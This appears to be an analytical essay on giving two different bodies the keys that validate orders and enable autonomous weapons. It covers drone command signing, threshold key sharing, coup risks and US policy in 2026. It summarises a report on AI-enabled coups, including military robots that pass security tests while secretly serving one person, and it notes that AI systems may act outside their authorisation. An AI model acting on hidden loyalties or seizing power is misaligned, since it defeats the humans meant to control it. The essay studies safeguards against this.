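If the plotters controlled a command post, they would already have both codes. The separation would not hinder them, because it is between the post and the crews. They would still face the two-person rule, colleagues who might refuse, and crews who might wonder why an order had come without warning. Blair expected submarine crews, but not silo crews, to seek confirmation of such an order. Checking the codes would not settle the crews' doubts, because the codes would match. It would not help in a disputed succession either, when two people claim to be president, because the command centre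 decides whose identity code counts.

Most plotters would presumably not want to start a nuclear war. They might want to stop a president from starting one, or to show foreign governments that they were in charge. Controlling a command post that holds the unlock codes would help with this too, because crews cannot fire on the president's order if the people there withhold the codes. The president would then have to reach an alternate post that was still loyal and had its own copies. The lock that keeps crews from acting alone therefore also lets the custodians of the codes veto a president's order without any legal authority to do so.

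Plotters in London would have no such veto over a submarine already at sea. They could refuse to transmit the prime minister's order, but they could not lock the missiles. A captain who believed the government had been destroyed could still open his letter. The officers best placed to misuse the weapons are on the submarine in Britain and in the command posts in the United States, at least until the first American order goes out.

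## Checking orders and enabling weapons when the recipient is a machine

In every arrangement described so far, a person must act on a genuine order before the weapon can be used, even on a British submarine, which needs no unlock code. That person uses an authenticator to judge whether the order is genuine, whereas an unlock code only has to operate a device.

An autonomous weapon may have nobody in that position. If it checks each command and carries out any that passes, the validating key that signs its commands is in effect also an unlock code, because whoever holds that key can make the weapon fire.

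Replacing the crew with a machine also removes the crew's doubts. Forsyth and his captain planned to listen for the BBC before they acted, but a machine that tests only the signature will act without that check.

When a machine receives the order, the key that validates the order also enables the weapon by default. A designer can separate the two functions by adding a lock that the validating key does not open.

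### Drones that act on any valid command

PX4 is an autopilot program for drones, and MAVLink is the protocol it uses to exchange messages with a ground station. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, an intruder on an unprotected link can use standard messages to write a new mission, start or stop the motors, crash the drone, or trigger an emergency landing with a false battery reading. Until the operator secures the link, the drone cannot distinguish its own ground station from an intruder.

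According to *MAVLink Message Signing*, PX4 can add a 13-byte signature to each message it sends and reject incoming messages that lack a correct one, though it still accepts some safety-critical messages without one. The operator has to switch this on, because the default setting accepts all messages. One of the other settings leaves the USB connection unsigned.

*CVE-2026-1579 Detail*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the default as a vulnerability. Without signing, an intruder who can reach the MAVLink interface can open an interactive shell and type instructions into the drone's computer. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the vulnerability as critical and gives its publication date as 31 March 2026.

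Signing doesn't separate validation from enablement. PX4 uses one secret key for the ground station, the autopilot and any onboard computer, camera or camera mount that communicates with them. Because they share the key, a compromised camera could in principle sign a command to start the motors without any other custodian's agreement.

PX4 is a good example of what happens when designers solve only the problem of validation. But it is general-purpose software, so its defaults are a poor guide to how armed forces protect their own links.

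### A design with two keys

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that an AI chip would need before it would run. The illustrative design below adapts that licence to a weapon and does not describe any weapon in service.

1. Technicians load two public keys into the weapon. One matches the validating key, which the commanding body holds. The other matches the enabling key, which a separate custodian holds.
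2. The custodian signs a licence with the enabling key. The licence names one weapon, an area, a start and end time, and a mission. It also has a serial number.
3. A lock in the firing circuit checks the licence. It rejects a bad signature, a licence for another weapon, or a serial number no higher than the last one it accepted.
4. The commander sends a command signed with the validating key. The weapon's main computer checks the signature, the date and the command's own serial number.
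5. The weapon can fire only if the command has passed its check and the lock holds a live licence that covers the attack.
6. When the licence expires, the lock breaks the firing circuit. The weapon can still fly home.

The last step follows an idea in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which describes chip licences as temporary passwords. When a licence expires, the chip could shut down or continue at reduced capacity. For an aircraft, shutting down completely could be more dangerous than losing only the ability to fire.

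In a stronger version, the weapon stores its firing software encrypted, and the custodian supplies the decryption key with the licence. A thief who can reach the circuits may bypass a yes-or-no check on a licence, but he can't run the software without the key. This protection lasts only until the weapon is first enabled, because the key is then inside it. The lock has to erase the key and the decrypted software when the licence ends.

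| What an opponent has | While the weapon has no live licence | While a licence is live |
|---|---|---|
| Validating key | The weapon accepts his commands but cannot fire | He can order any attack the licence covers |
| Enabling key | He can enable the weapon but cannot order an attack | He can extend the licence but cannot order an attack |
| Both keys | He can enable the weapon and order any attack | He can extend the licence and order any attack |

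While a licence is live, the validating key is again an unlock code, within the licence's limits. A US missile crew is in a similar position after it receives the universal unlock code, except that the licence expires by itself. A narrow licence, such as one for a single valley and four hours, also gives an opponent much less to exploit than one for a whole country and a month.

The lock has a further use, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, may itself act outside its authorisation.

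The lock should be separate from the computer that reads commands. If one program checks both signatures, an intruder who alters that program defeats both checks. Sandia's separation of safety devices from permissive action links is a useful model.

Serial numbers are meant to stop anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie suggests recording used licences in a counter that can only go up. A chip may have as few as tens or hundreds of bits to spare for this, so it might accept only a limited number of licences in its life. This limit would matter less for a weapon that needs one licence per mission.

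Alternatively, the device can generate a random number that the custodian must include in the signed reply. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) uses this method. The method needs no record of old licences, but it requires two-way communication. A counter works even if the weapon can only receive messages, so it suits a weapon that an enemy may jam.

### Dividing the enabling key

A single custodian could misuse the enabling key or be unreachable when a commander needs a licence. Threshold sharing reduces both risks by dividing a key among n custodians so that any k of them can release it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979.

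When k is two, the method works because two points fix a straight line and one point does not. Whoever sets up the system chooses a line whose height at position 0 is the key, and gives each custodian the line's height at a different position.

The arithmetic can be modulo 101, as in Johansson's authentication scheme. Suppose that the key is 42 and the randomly chosen slope is 30. The three custodians receive these shares:

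- Position 1: 42 + 30 = 72
- Position 2: 42 + 60 = 102, which wraps round to 1
- Position 3: 42 + 90 = 132, which wraps round to 31

If the custodians at positions 1 and 3 pool their shares, they can calculate that the height changes by 31 − 72 = −41 over two steps. Modulo 101, −41 is the same as 60, so the slope is 60 / 2 = 30. Subtracting 30 from the height at position 1 gives the key, 72 − 30 = 42.

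The custodian at position 1 can't work out the key alone. He knows only that the key plus the slope makes 72, and each of the 101 possible keys has one slope that fits. To require three custodians, the designer uses a parabola instead of a line. In general, a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1.

Whoever combines the shares of a split key sees the whole key. If custodians need the key only to sign licences, they can avoid this by each using a separate signing key and having the weapon count the valid signatures. Petrie proposes this for AI chips, with either every regulator signing or a fraction such as two-thirds. But counting signatures doesn't decrypt anything, so a weapon with encrypted functions would still need shares of a secret, preferably combined inside its lock.

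### What a second key adds

A hypothetical example shows how much the two-key design could achieve. Suppose one body holds the validating key, and any two of three custodians can release the enabling key. In a given period, an opponent has a 5% chance of compromising any one key or share, and each attempt is independent of the others.

The opponent gets the enabling key if he compromises exactly two shares or all three:

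3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

He gets both keys with probability 0.05 × 0.00725 = 0.00036, or about 1 in 2,800. If the weapon had only the validating key, his chance would be 1 in 20.

Suppose that one actor has a probability of 0.02 of capturing everything at once. This might be a government that controls all the custodians or a supplier whose software they all use. The total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00036, or about 0.0204, and the single actor accounts for about 98 per cent of it.

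We can use the same calculation to find how often a legitimate commander could use the weapon. If each custodian is reachable with probability 0.95, at least two of the three are reachable with probability 0.99275. The commander can then get both keys with probability 0.95 × 0.99275 = 0.943, compared with 0.95 if there were no enabling key.

| Enabling key | Opponent can fire, independent risks only | Opponent can fire, with a 0.02 risk of total capture | Commander can fire |
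|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.95 |
| One custodian | 0.0025 | 0.022 | 0.903 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.00036 | 0.020 | 0.943 |
| All 3 | 0.000006 | 0.020 | 0.815 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.00006 | 0.020 | 0.949 |

If the risks are independent, moving from two of three custodians to three of five makes the weapon both safer and more available. If total capture is possible, however, the move barely improves safety, lowering the overall risk only from 0.0204 to 0.0201. Halving the risk of total capture would lower the overall risk to 0.0104. A designer who already has three custodians should therefore work on making them independent before adding more, though which bodies could be independent enough is both a political and a technical question.

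*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about layers of safeguards in general. Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently, so the paper spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations.

A single cause can also make every share unavailable. For example, a jammer near the weapon could cut it off from all the custodians at once, and extra shares would not help.

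### What exists and what is still a proposal

Anyone who uses the PX4 drone autopilot can sign commands, but a signature only validates a command and does not enable a weapon. Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, are the obvious working example of enablement. Analysts have proposed similar use controls for portable missiles, which are easy to steal. Most of the detailed work on licences that expire concerns AI chips.

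The tools now used on chips locate a processor but do not control whether it runs. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, a tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025 verifies the identity and location of more than 100,000 chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location verification. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place.

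In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before going online, which would be enablement in the sense used here.

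Petrie's licence exists only as a design. It specifies how many clock cycles a particular chip may run, and the chip counts them down and halts at zero. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. He inferred from Nvidia's public documents that its H100 chip already had the necessary security features. He warned that the estimate was rough because the chips' details are not public.

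*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes building the check into the hardware instead, in thousands of independent "security blocks" spread through each chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. This design is also a proposal, and it would work only in chips that manufacturers have not yet made.

Weapons have attracted fewer detailed designs, and two of them differ sharply on where the key should come from.

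Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed that the weapon should generate its own "codified key" each time it senses a target. The key's segments include the weapon's identity, the time, the target's characteristics, and whether the target appears hostile, friendly or neutral. The key then triggers a switching rule. One rule permits a pre-programmed attack, another leaves the decision to a human operator, and another forbids the attack. If the key triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for a new key.

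In this scheme no custodian outside the weapon holds the key, so nobody can withhold it. An enemy who can make a bus look like a tank has in effect forged the key. Musandu anticipates this and calls the results "induced attacks". His scheme may still help test whether a target is lawful, but it does not divide control between two bodies. He published neither computer code nor hardware.

In the architecture that Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, a commander's mission plan becomes a signed legal document with some clauses in a form that a machine can apply. A dedicated chip in the weapon tests each action against those clauses. Selected kinds of attack also need approval from two separate systems outside the weapon, the commander's and a legal officer's. Each system contributes a share of a credential only if its own check allows the attack, and the weapon can proceed only when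 enough shares have arrived. This is the nearest published equivalent of the two-key design with threshold sharing.

It is still a design. A supercomputer simulation is under way, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet reported results. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and acknowledge that some of their claims need a formal specification and an explicit account of the threats.

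They also cite tests of a simpler idea, a layer of fixed rules that sits outside an AI model and checks its output. Researchers at Flinders University scored about 12,600 responses from four leading models, and the layer improved all four. The tests covered single answers to public-sector questions and did not involve autonomous action. The results are some evidence for putting the check outside the model, but little evidence of how it would perform in a weapon under attack.

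### Jamming and the length of a licence

A weapon that needed permission at the moment of firing would be useless whenever an enemy jammed its link. The custodian can avoid this by issuing a licence in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that offline licences can control chips with no network connection. Blycha and colleagues apply the same principle to weapons by loading the limits on area, period and types of target before launch. A weapon that loses its link is then still authorised to act, but only within those limits.

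The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone flying in mountains, where its operators expect to lose contact. A chip on board blocks any manoeuvre outside the plan, whether or not the drone is in contact with its operators. When contact returns, the drone sends back a record of what the chip allowed and blocked.

The drawback of working offline is that nobody can withdraw the licence during the jamming. If the custodian decides to cancel a six-hour licence at a random moment during its term, the weapon will remain enabled for another three hours on average. A target may become unlawful in that time, for instance because civilians have arrived, and the commander would then have a duty to call off the attack but no means of doing so.

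Shorter licences reduce this danger but make the weapon depend on the link again. With one-hour licences, a six-hour mission needs five renewals. If each renewal has a 0.9 probability of getting through, the probability that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Choosing a licence length therefore involves the always/never dilemma, because longer licences favour positive control at the expense of negative control.

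Limits on where a weapon can fire are also weaker than limits on when it can fire. A weapon can track time with a clock inside its lock, much as Petrie's chip counts its own cycles. But it often gets its position from outside signals, which an enemy may jam or imitate. False navigation signals could make the lock treat the weapon as inside its permitted area and allow it to fire when it is actually outside.

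### Capture

Petrie acknowledges that his design is open to physical attack on the chip. He takes some comfort that the attack may need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This argument doesn't carry over to a captured weapon, because the attacker may need only one chip, whereas someone training a large AI model needs thousands.

A captor who takes a weapon containing only public keys gets nothing that would let him sign commands to other weapons. If a fleet shared one secret key, as the parts of a PX4 system do, he could extract it from one machine and command the rest. If he captures a weapon while its licence is live, he may also find its decrypted functions, and he might connect his own equipment directly to the firing circuit.

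Blycha and colleagues would store the weapon's credentials in hardware from which nobody can extract them, and would cancel a captured device's credentials so that friendly systems reject it. An enemy could still take the device apart.

Musandu goes further, proposing rules that would disarm a weapon if civilians or other non-hostile people captured it and destroy it if an enemy did. Unlike the self-destroying safes in Kennedy's plan, the weapon would have to identify who had captured it, and a mistake could kill the people who found it.

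Captors may also seize unused licences. Petrie worries that chip owners could stockpile licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing them. He proposes that the regulator require proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more. Giving weapon licences a fixed end date limits the problem, because stolen ones soon expire.

### Updates that replace the check

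The two keys matter only if the weapon's software keeps checking for them. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the chip's firmware, the basic software that starts and controls the device. The chip accepts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace the public key or remove the check. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal the signing key or persuade an employee to insert a back door.

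The manufacturer thus has a third key that overrides the other two. If an opponent compromises it with the same probability as the others, the risk in the earlier example rises from 0.00036 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00036, or 0.0503. This is no lower than the risk for a weapon with only a validating key.

The designer could put the enabling check into memory that no update can alter, but then nobody could correct a mistake in it or replace the public key if someone stole the enabling key. The other option is to require both bodies to sign every update, so that replacing the check is as hard as getting permission to fire. Urgent repairs would also need both signatures, which might leave a known flaw unfixed for longer.

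An attacker could also reinstall an old, flawed version of the software, because its signature stays valid after the manufacturer releases a better version. To prevent this, Petrie uses another counter that only goes up, which records the oldest version the device may accept. This protects a device only after somebody has installed the newer version and raised the counter.

An update can also change the AI system that chooses targets while leaving the lock intact. Blycha and colleagues list this as a risk for armed forces because retraining in the field may produce a system that differs from the one the lawyers reviewed. They would register the exact state of the model and treat an unauthorised change as a reason to withdraw its authority. However, their proposed scheme compares the model with the registered version only at certain events. Between checks, a weapon could have a valid command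 and a live licence and still select targets in a way that nobody had approved.

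## Giving validation and enablement of autonomous forces to different bodies

A coup needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. When retired French generals rebelled in Algeria in April 1961, many conscripts ignored them and the revolt collapsed within days. A president who sent troops to close the parliament would run the same risk.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that risk. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, and would then need no human supporters. The head of an AI company could also build military robots that pass security tests but secretly serve him. The report is about future systems more capable than people, which it argues could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

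Many coups have succeeded because troops obeyed the plotters, so soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. But a plotter can't be sure beforehand who will obey, and he risks exposure each time he asks. A machine that carries out any valid command removes both problems for the plotter.

Rulers may find this attractive for defensive reasons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggested that a nuclear-armed regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control. Automation would also prevent generals from blocking an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out.

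Online commenters later warned that the plotter in the Forethought report might end up handing power to the AI, because he would have to trust it to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Others point out that a small group with strong cyber tools might need only a well-timed disruption instead of overwhelming force, and locks on weapons would do little to stop that.

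For military systems, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several independent providers and that auditors look for secret loyalties. They also recommend that no single person be able to direct enough of the AI to stage a coup. Giving the validating and enabling keys to different bodies is one way to carry this out.

### Three ways to hold the keys

In the two-key design, a commander signs orders with the validating key, and a weapon can fire only while it holds a live licence signed with the enabling key. The table compares three ways of assigning those keys, assuming that the locks work and that the force has no human crews.

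| Danger | The command holds both keys | The command validates and a separate custodian enables | Several bodies share both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's power grab | Only officers in the command can refuse | The custodian can refuse, unless the leader controls it | Enough bodies acting together can refuse |
| Military coup | Nobody can stop plotters who hold the command | The weapons lock when their licences expire, unless plotters also seize the custodian | Plotters must win over or seize enough bodies |
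| Rogue supplier | The keys are no obstacle if its software checks them | The lock stops it between licences, if another firm built the lock | As with a separate custodian |
| Foreign attack on the key-holders | One successful attack can silence or capture the force | Destroying the custodian disarms the force as licences expire | The enemy must reach several bodies |
| Who could paralyse defence | The command | The command or the custodian | Any group large enough to block |

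A single body that both validates orders and enables forces would resemble the US nuclear command posts, which hold both the authenticators and the unlock codes. But a command post still needs a missile crew to carry out a launch. In an automated force, the few officers who sign commands may be the only people left who can refuse, and a leader can replace them.

With a separate custodian, the leader has to convince someone else. A leader planning a coup might ask for a licence to fight terrorists in the capital, so the custodian needs its own information about what is happening there. Cryptography can't provide that information. As Blycha and colleagues note, current protocols can show that an AI agent was technically authorised, but not whether anyone validly granted that authority.

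If the custodian is outside the military, this arrangement would hinder military plotters more than it would a leader. The validating key lets plotters command the weapons only until the licences run out. To keep control after that, they would also have to capture the custodian, which should therefore have its own premises and guards who don't answer to the command.

The custodian can't stage a coup with the enabling key alone, but it could decide a disputed succession by enabling only one side's weapons.

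Sharing the validating key is harder, because if three of five bodies had to sign every command, a drone would often lose its target before they finished. The bodies could instead share a master key and use it to certify each commander's own key, letting the commander sign orders alone. In a coup, they could refuse to certify the plotters' appointees and cancel existing certificates. A drone out of contact would not receive the cancellation, so the certificates would also need expiry dates.

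Sharing also creates a risk of paralysis that no choice of threshold removes. If any k of n bodies can enable the weapons, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block them. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each extra signature a plotter needs makes it easier for a minority to paralyse the force. The table shows this for five bodies, two of which the leader already controls.

| Signatures needed to enable | Further bodies the leader must win over | Refusals needed to block |
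|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

With a threshold of four, an enemy who silenced two bodies could stop new licences. A government can improve both figures only by adding bodies, which helps only if the bodies are independent.

None of the arrangements deals well with a rogue supplier. A separate lock can stop a secretly disloyal robot from acting until the robot receives a licence, but then it can attack anything the licence covers. Buying from several suppliers limits the damage. If five firms each supply a fifth of the force, a disloyal firm controls only its own fifth, unless all five use the same underlying AI model.

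It seems most practical for the command alone to validate orders and for several bodies to share the enabling key. Commanders issue orders far more often than they need new licences, so sharing the enabling key takes less time than sharing validation would. Keeping validation with the command also leaves one body responsible for how the force fights.

### Drones that fly every day

The nuclear comparison weakens once a war starts. A nuclear weapon may stay locked until it is retired, while armies at war use drones every day. A custodian asked to approve every attack would either delay the fighting or start approving requests without reading them.

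Fully autonomous attacks still seem to be rare. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes one from about two years earlier, in which ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said his side knew "everything will be dead" in the selected area. By contrast, NPR reported in November 2026 that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*.

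A nuclear weapon is of little use to coup plotters trying to control a city, but armed drones could threaten a crowd or a parliament. Drones are also cheap, and plotters could buy or build some without locks. A lock in the firing circuit would not stop unarmed machines from watching streets and blocking doors. However, a single wrongly enabled drone can do only limited harm, so the custodian can accept a rate of error that would be intolerable with nuclear weapons.

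The US nuclear system is also a weaker precedent than it appears, because it has never relied on a body outside the military that could refuse to release the unlock codes.

Daily use pushes the custodian towards granting standing permission. Suppose a country has 10,000 reusable armed drones and 1,000 of them each fly one mission a day. The average number of drones enabled at any moment is the number of licences that start each hour times their length in hours.

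| Form of licence | Drones enabled at any moment | Decisions for the custodian |
|---|---|---|
| One drone for six hours | About 250 | 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds |
| A unit of 50 drones for 24 hours | About 1,000 | 20 a day |
| The whole fleet for 30 days | 10,000 | About 12 a year |

The monthly licence is convenient but offers little protection. A coup may be over in a day or two, and plotters would wait for a renewal, which would give them almost the whole month.

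A six-hour licence gives plotters much less time, but it leaves the custodian 86 seconds for each request. The custodian would probably have to automate most approvals, and plotters could then target the program that grants them. The daily licence for a unit is a compromise, because 20 decisions a day are few enough for people to consider.

Limits on territory may be more useful than limits on time, because a coup and the defence of a border usually need weapons in different places. The custodian could grant long licences for the border and the sea, while licences for the capital and other cities would be short and require more signatures. A leader could then fight a foreign war for months without being able to use the same drones against his own parliament.

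A licence that excludes home territory works badly for an invaded country. In Ukraine, it would have ruled out the attack in Bakhmut. Enemy drones may also reach the capital. A licence could let defenders shoot down aircraft over the city but not attack people or vehicles on the ground, though it would then depend on the weapon's ability to tell them apart. False navigation signals could also make a weapon register the wrong location. A boundary also doesn't protect the people inside it. If a drone attacks everything in a selected area, a licence for a town square permits it to kill anyone there.

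A custodian can limit the scale of a coup by capping the number of live licences. If it never allows more than 500 in a force of 10,000 drones, plotters can't use the other 9,500. The custodian has to keep count, because the lock in one drone can't detect how many others are enabled. The cap also limits defenders, who must wait for more licences if an enemy sends 2,000 drones at once. A reserve of emergency licences would help, but anyone who could release it could also get around the cap.

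### Delay, deadlock and decapitation

Commanders would object first to the delay. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on approving counter-drone systems. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials who reject a request must give a signed explanation, and a request unanswered after 30 days goes to the secretary's front office.

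Part of the reply is also in the memo, which directs officials to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests show low or manageable risk, while the longer paperwork continues. A custodian could similarly grant licences before a crisis. The comparison is loose because the memo covers approving equipment and doesn't change the rules for operating it. Advance licences also help only with attacks that somebody foresaw.

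Deadlock is more serious, because custodians may disagree for good reasons while an enemy advances. The rules have to specify what happens if they can't decide. Licences for the border could renew automatically unless a majority voted to stop them, while licences for cities would lapse unless a majority renewed them. A deadlock would then leave the border defended and the drones in cities locked. Plotters on the border would benefit from the automatic renewal but would still have to bring other forces to the capital.

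An enemy might also kill the custodians or cut their communications. The custodians could have successors in other places and prepare an emergency licence that takes effect if all contact ceases, much as British prime ministers write letters to submarine captains. But a leader could trigger the licence by cutting the links himself and blaming the enemy. Limiting the emergency licence to areas outside the country would remove most of that risk, though the licence would then not help a country that has to fight at home.

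The countries most exposed to decapitation would probably be the least willing to accept a custodian. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, the more attractive risky automation becomes. Such a state is unlikely to want another body whose loss could disarm its forces.

### Custodians whom the leader appoints

A custodian who owes his job to the leader may not restrain the leader. This is the hardest objection to answer, because a government could give two offices separate sets of keys and still leave one person in control of both.

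Recent US experience suggests how an internal check can weaken without anyone abolishing it. The Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI division to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled only three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest, according to a congressional watchdog cited in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division helps teach the department's AI guidelines and cannot block a weapon, so the case shows neglect of an advisory body rather than the defeat of one that controls access to weapons.

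Waivers are another way to bypass a check. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security changed its AI policy in 2026 to let its own chief AI officer waive prohibitions on AI uses, if the exception is lawful and consistent with governmentwide policy. An enabling key would give little protection if a member of the leader's staff could waive the need for it.

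A better design would let different branches of government appoint the custodians, whose terms could be long and staggered. If five custodians served ten years each, with one place falling vacant every two years, a president in office for four years could normally fill only two places. The law should also require a fixed number of signatures, such as three out of five. If it required only a majority of the custodians in office, a leader could leave two places empty and then need only two signatures.

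The legislature could hold one of the keys. At present, Congress can't legally enforce its requirements on a disobedient executive and has to rely on money, oversight and impeachment, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Withholding a licence, unlike passing an ordinary statute, would take effect without the executive's cooperation. But the executive would still buy and maintain the weapons. If it could order some without locks, or replace the locks during repairs, withholding Congress's key would not prevent those weapons from being used. Inspectors from outside the command would have to check the weapons regularly.

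Legislators can be compliant too. The same article says many members of Congress fear the president will oppose them in primary elections. Giving shares to bodies with different reasons for loyalty, such as a court, an opposition party and a regional government, would make it harder for one person to win them all over. It would also give people with no military experience a veto over defence. In the United States, the constitutional objection to the Betts and Waxman proposal would apply more strongly to these bodies, because they could refuse a licence for a lawful order.

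### Rules and practice in late 2026

No public source shows that any state gives validation and enablement of its autonomous weapons to different bodies. This is only weak evidence that none does, because of the secrecy around these weapons. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon said it could not comment on any particular system. But the published US rules do not require such a division.

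The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. Its latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. According to Breaking Defense, a military news website, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development.

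These reviews approve a type of weapon, while an enabling key would control each weapon's use. Once a drone model has passed, the directive does not require commanders to get a licence from another body before a mission. The reviewers also belong to the same department as the commanders.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No reissued version appears to be public as of early December.

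Other US policy is moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays Bloomberg's reading of the unpublished document. The doctrine also states that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the response is compatible with the doctrine's statements about future systems.

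Congress is considering firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate an action, and records of how a weapon chose its targets. The ability to terminate an action is a weaker safeguard than an enabling key that expires, because jamming can block a stop command but can't extend the key. The draft would also leave the power to stop a weapon with its operators, who might be the plotters.

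The draft is not yet law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but the Senate had not taken up its bill by mid-November, when committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

The Senate draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for nuclear targeting. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in its journal *Arms Control Today*, argues that security agreements between states must now turn this principle into operational safeguards.

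Rules on human control are meant to prevent machines from deciding to use force, and they do not prevent a coup. A president who ordered an automated force to attack his opponents would satisfy a rule that a human must decide. To restrain him, the rule would have to require approval from a second person whom he does not control.

International rules are further off. In September 2026, US and Russian negotiators removed a requirement that humans verify AI-selected targets from a draft UN text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays Washington Post reporting. In November, 128 countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone.

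The Pentagon plans to put its autonomous forces under one commander. Hegseth's memorandum of 30 September created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by early December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines.

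A single command could make training and purchasing more efficient, but it could also put more armed machines under one person's direction, which Davidson and colleagues warn against. The published plans cover money, staff and equipment, but not who would hold the keys. A government could still add a separate custodian, which would be easier before the services buy thousands of weapons without a suitable lock.

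For now, the outside body most able to withhold something an autonomous force needs may be a supplier. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, came into dispute in February 2026 over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier that refuses such work acts a little like a custodian, although no voter or legislature chose it. The effect of its refusal depends on where the model runs. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can cut off access, which could also paralyse a force that relied on the model. If the military has its own copy, the supplier may have only its contract to rely on.
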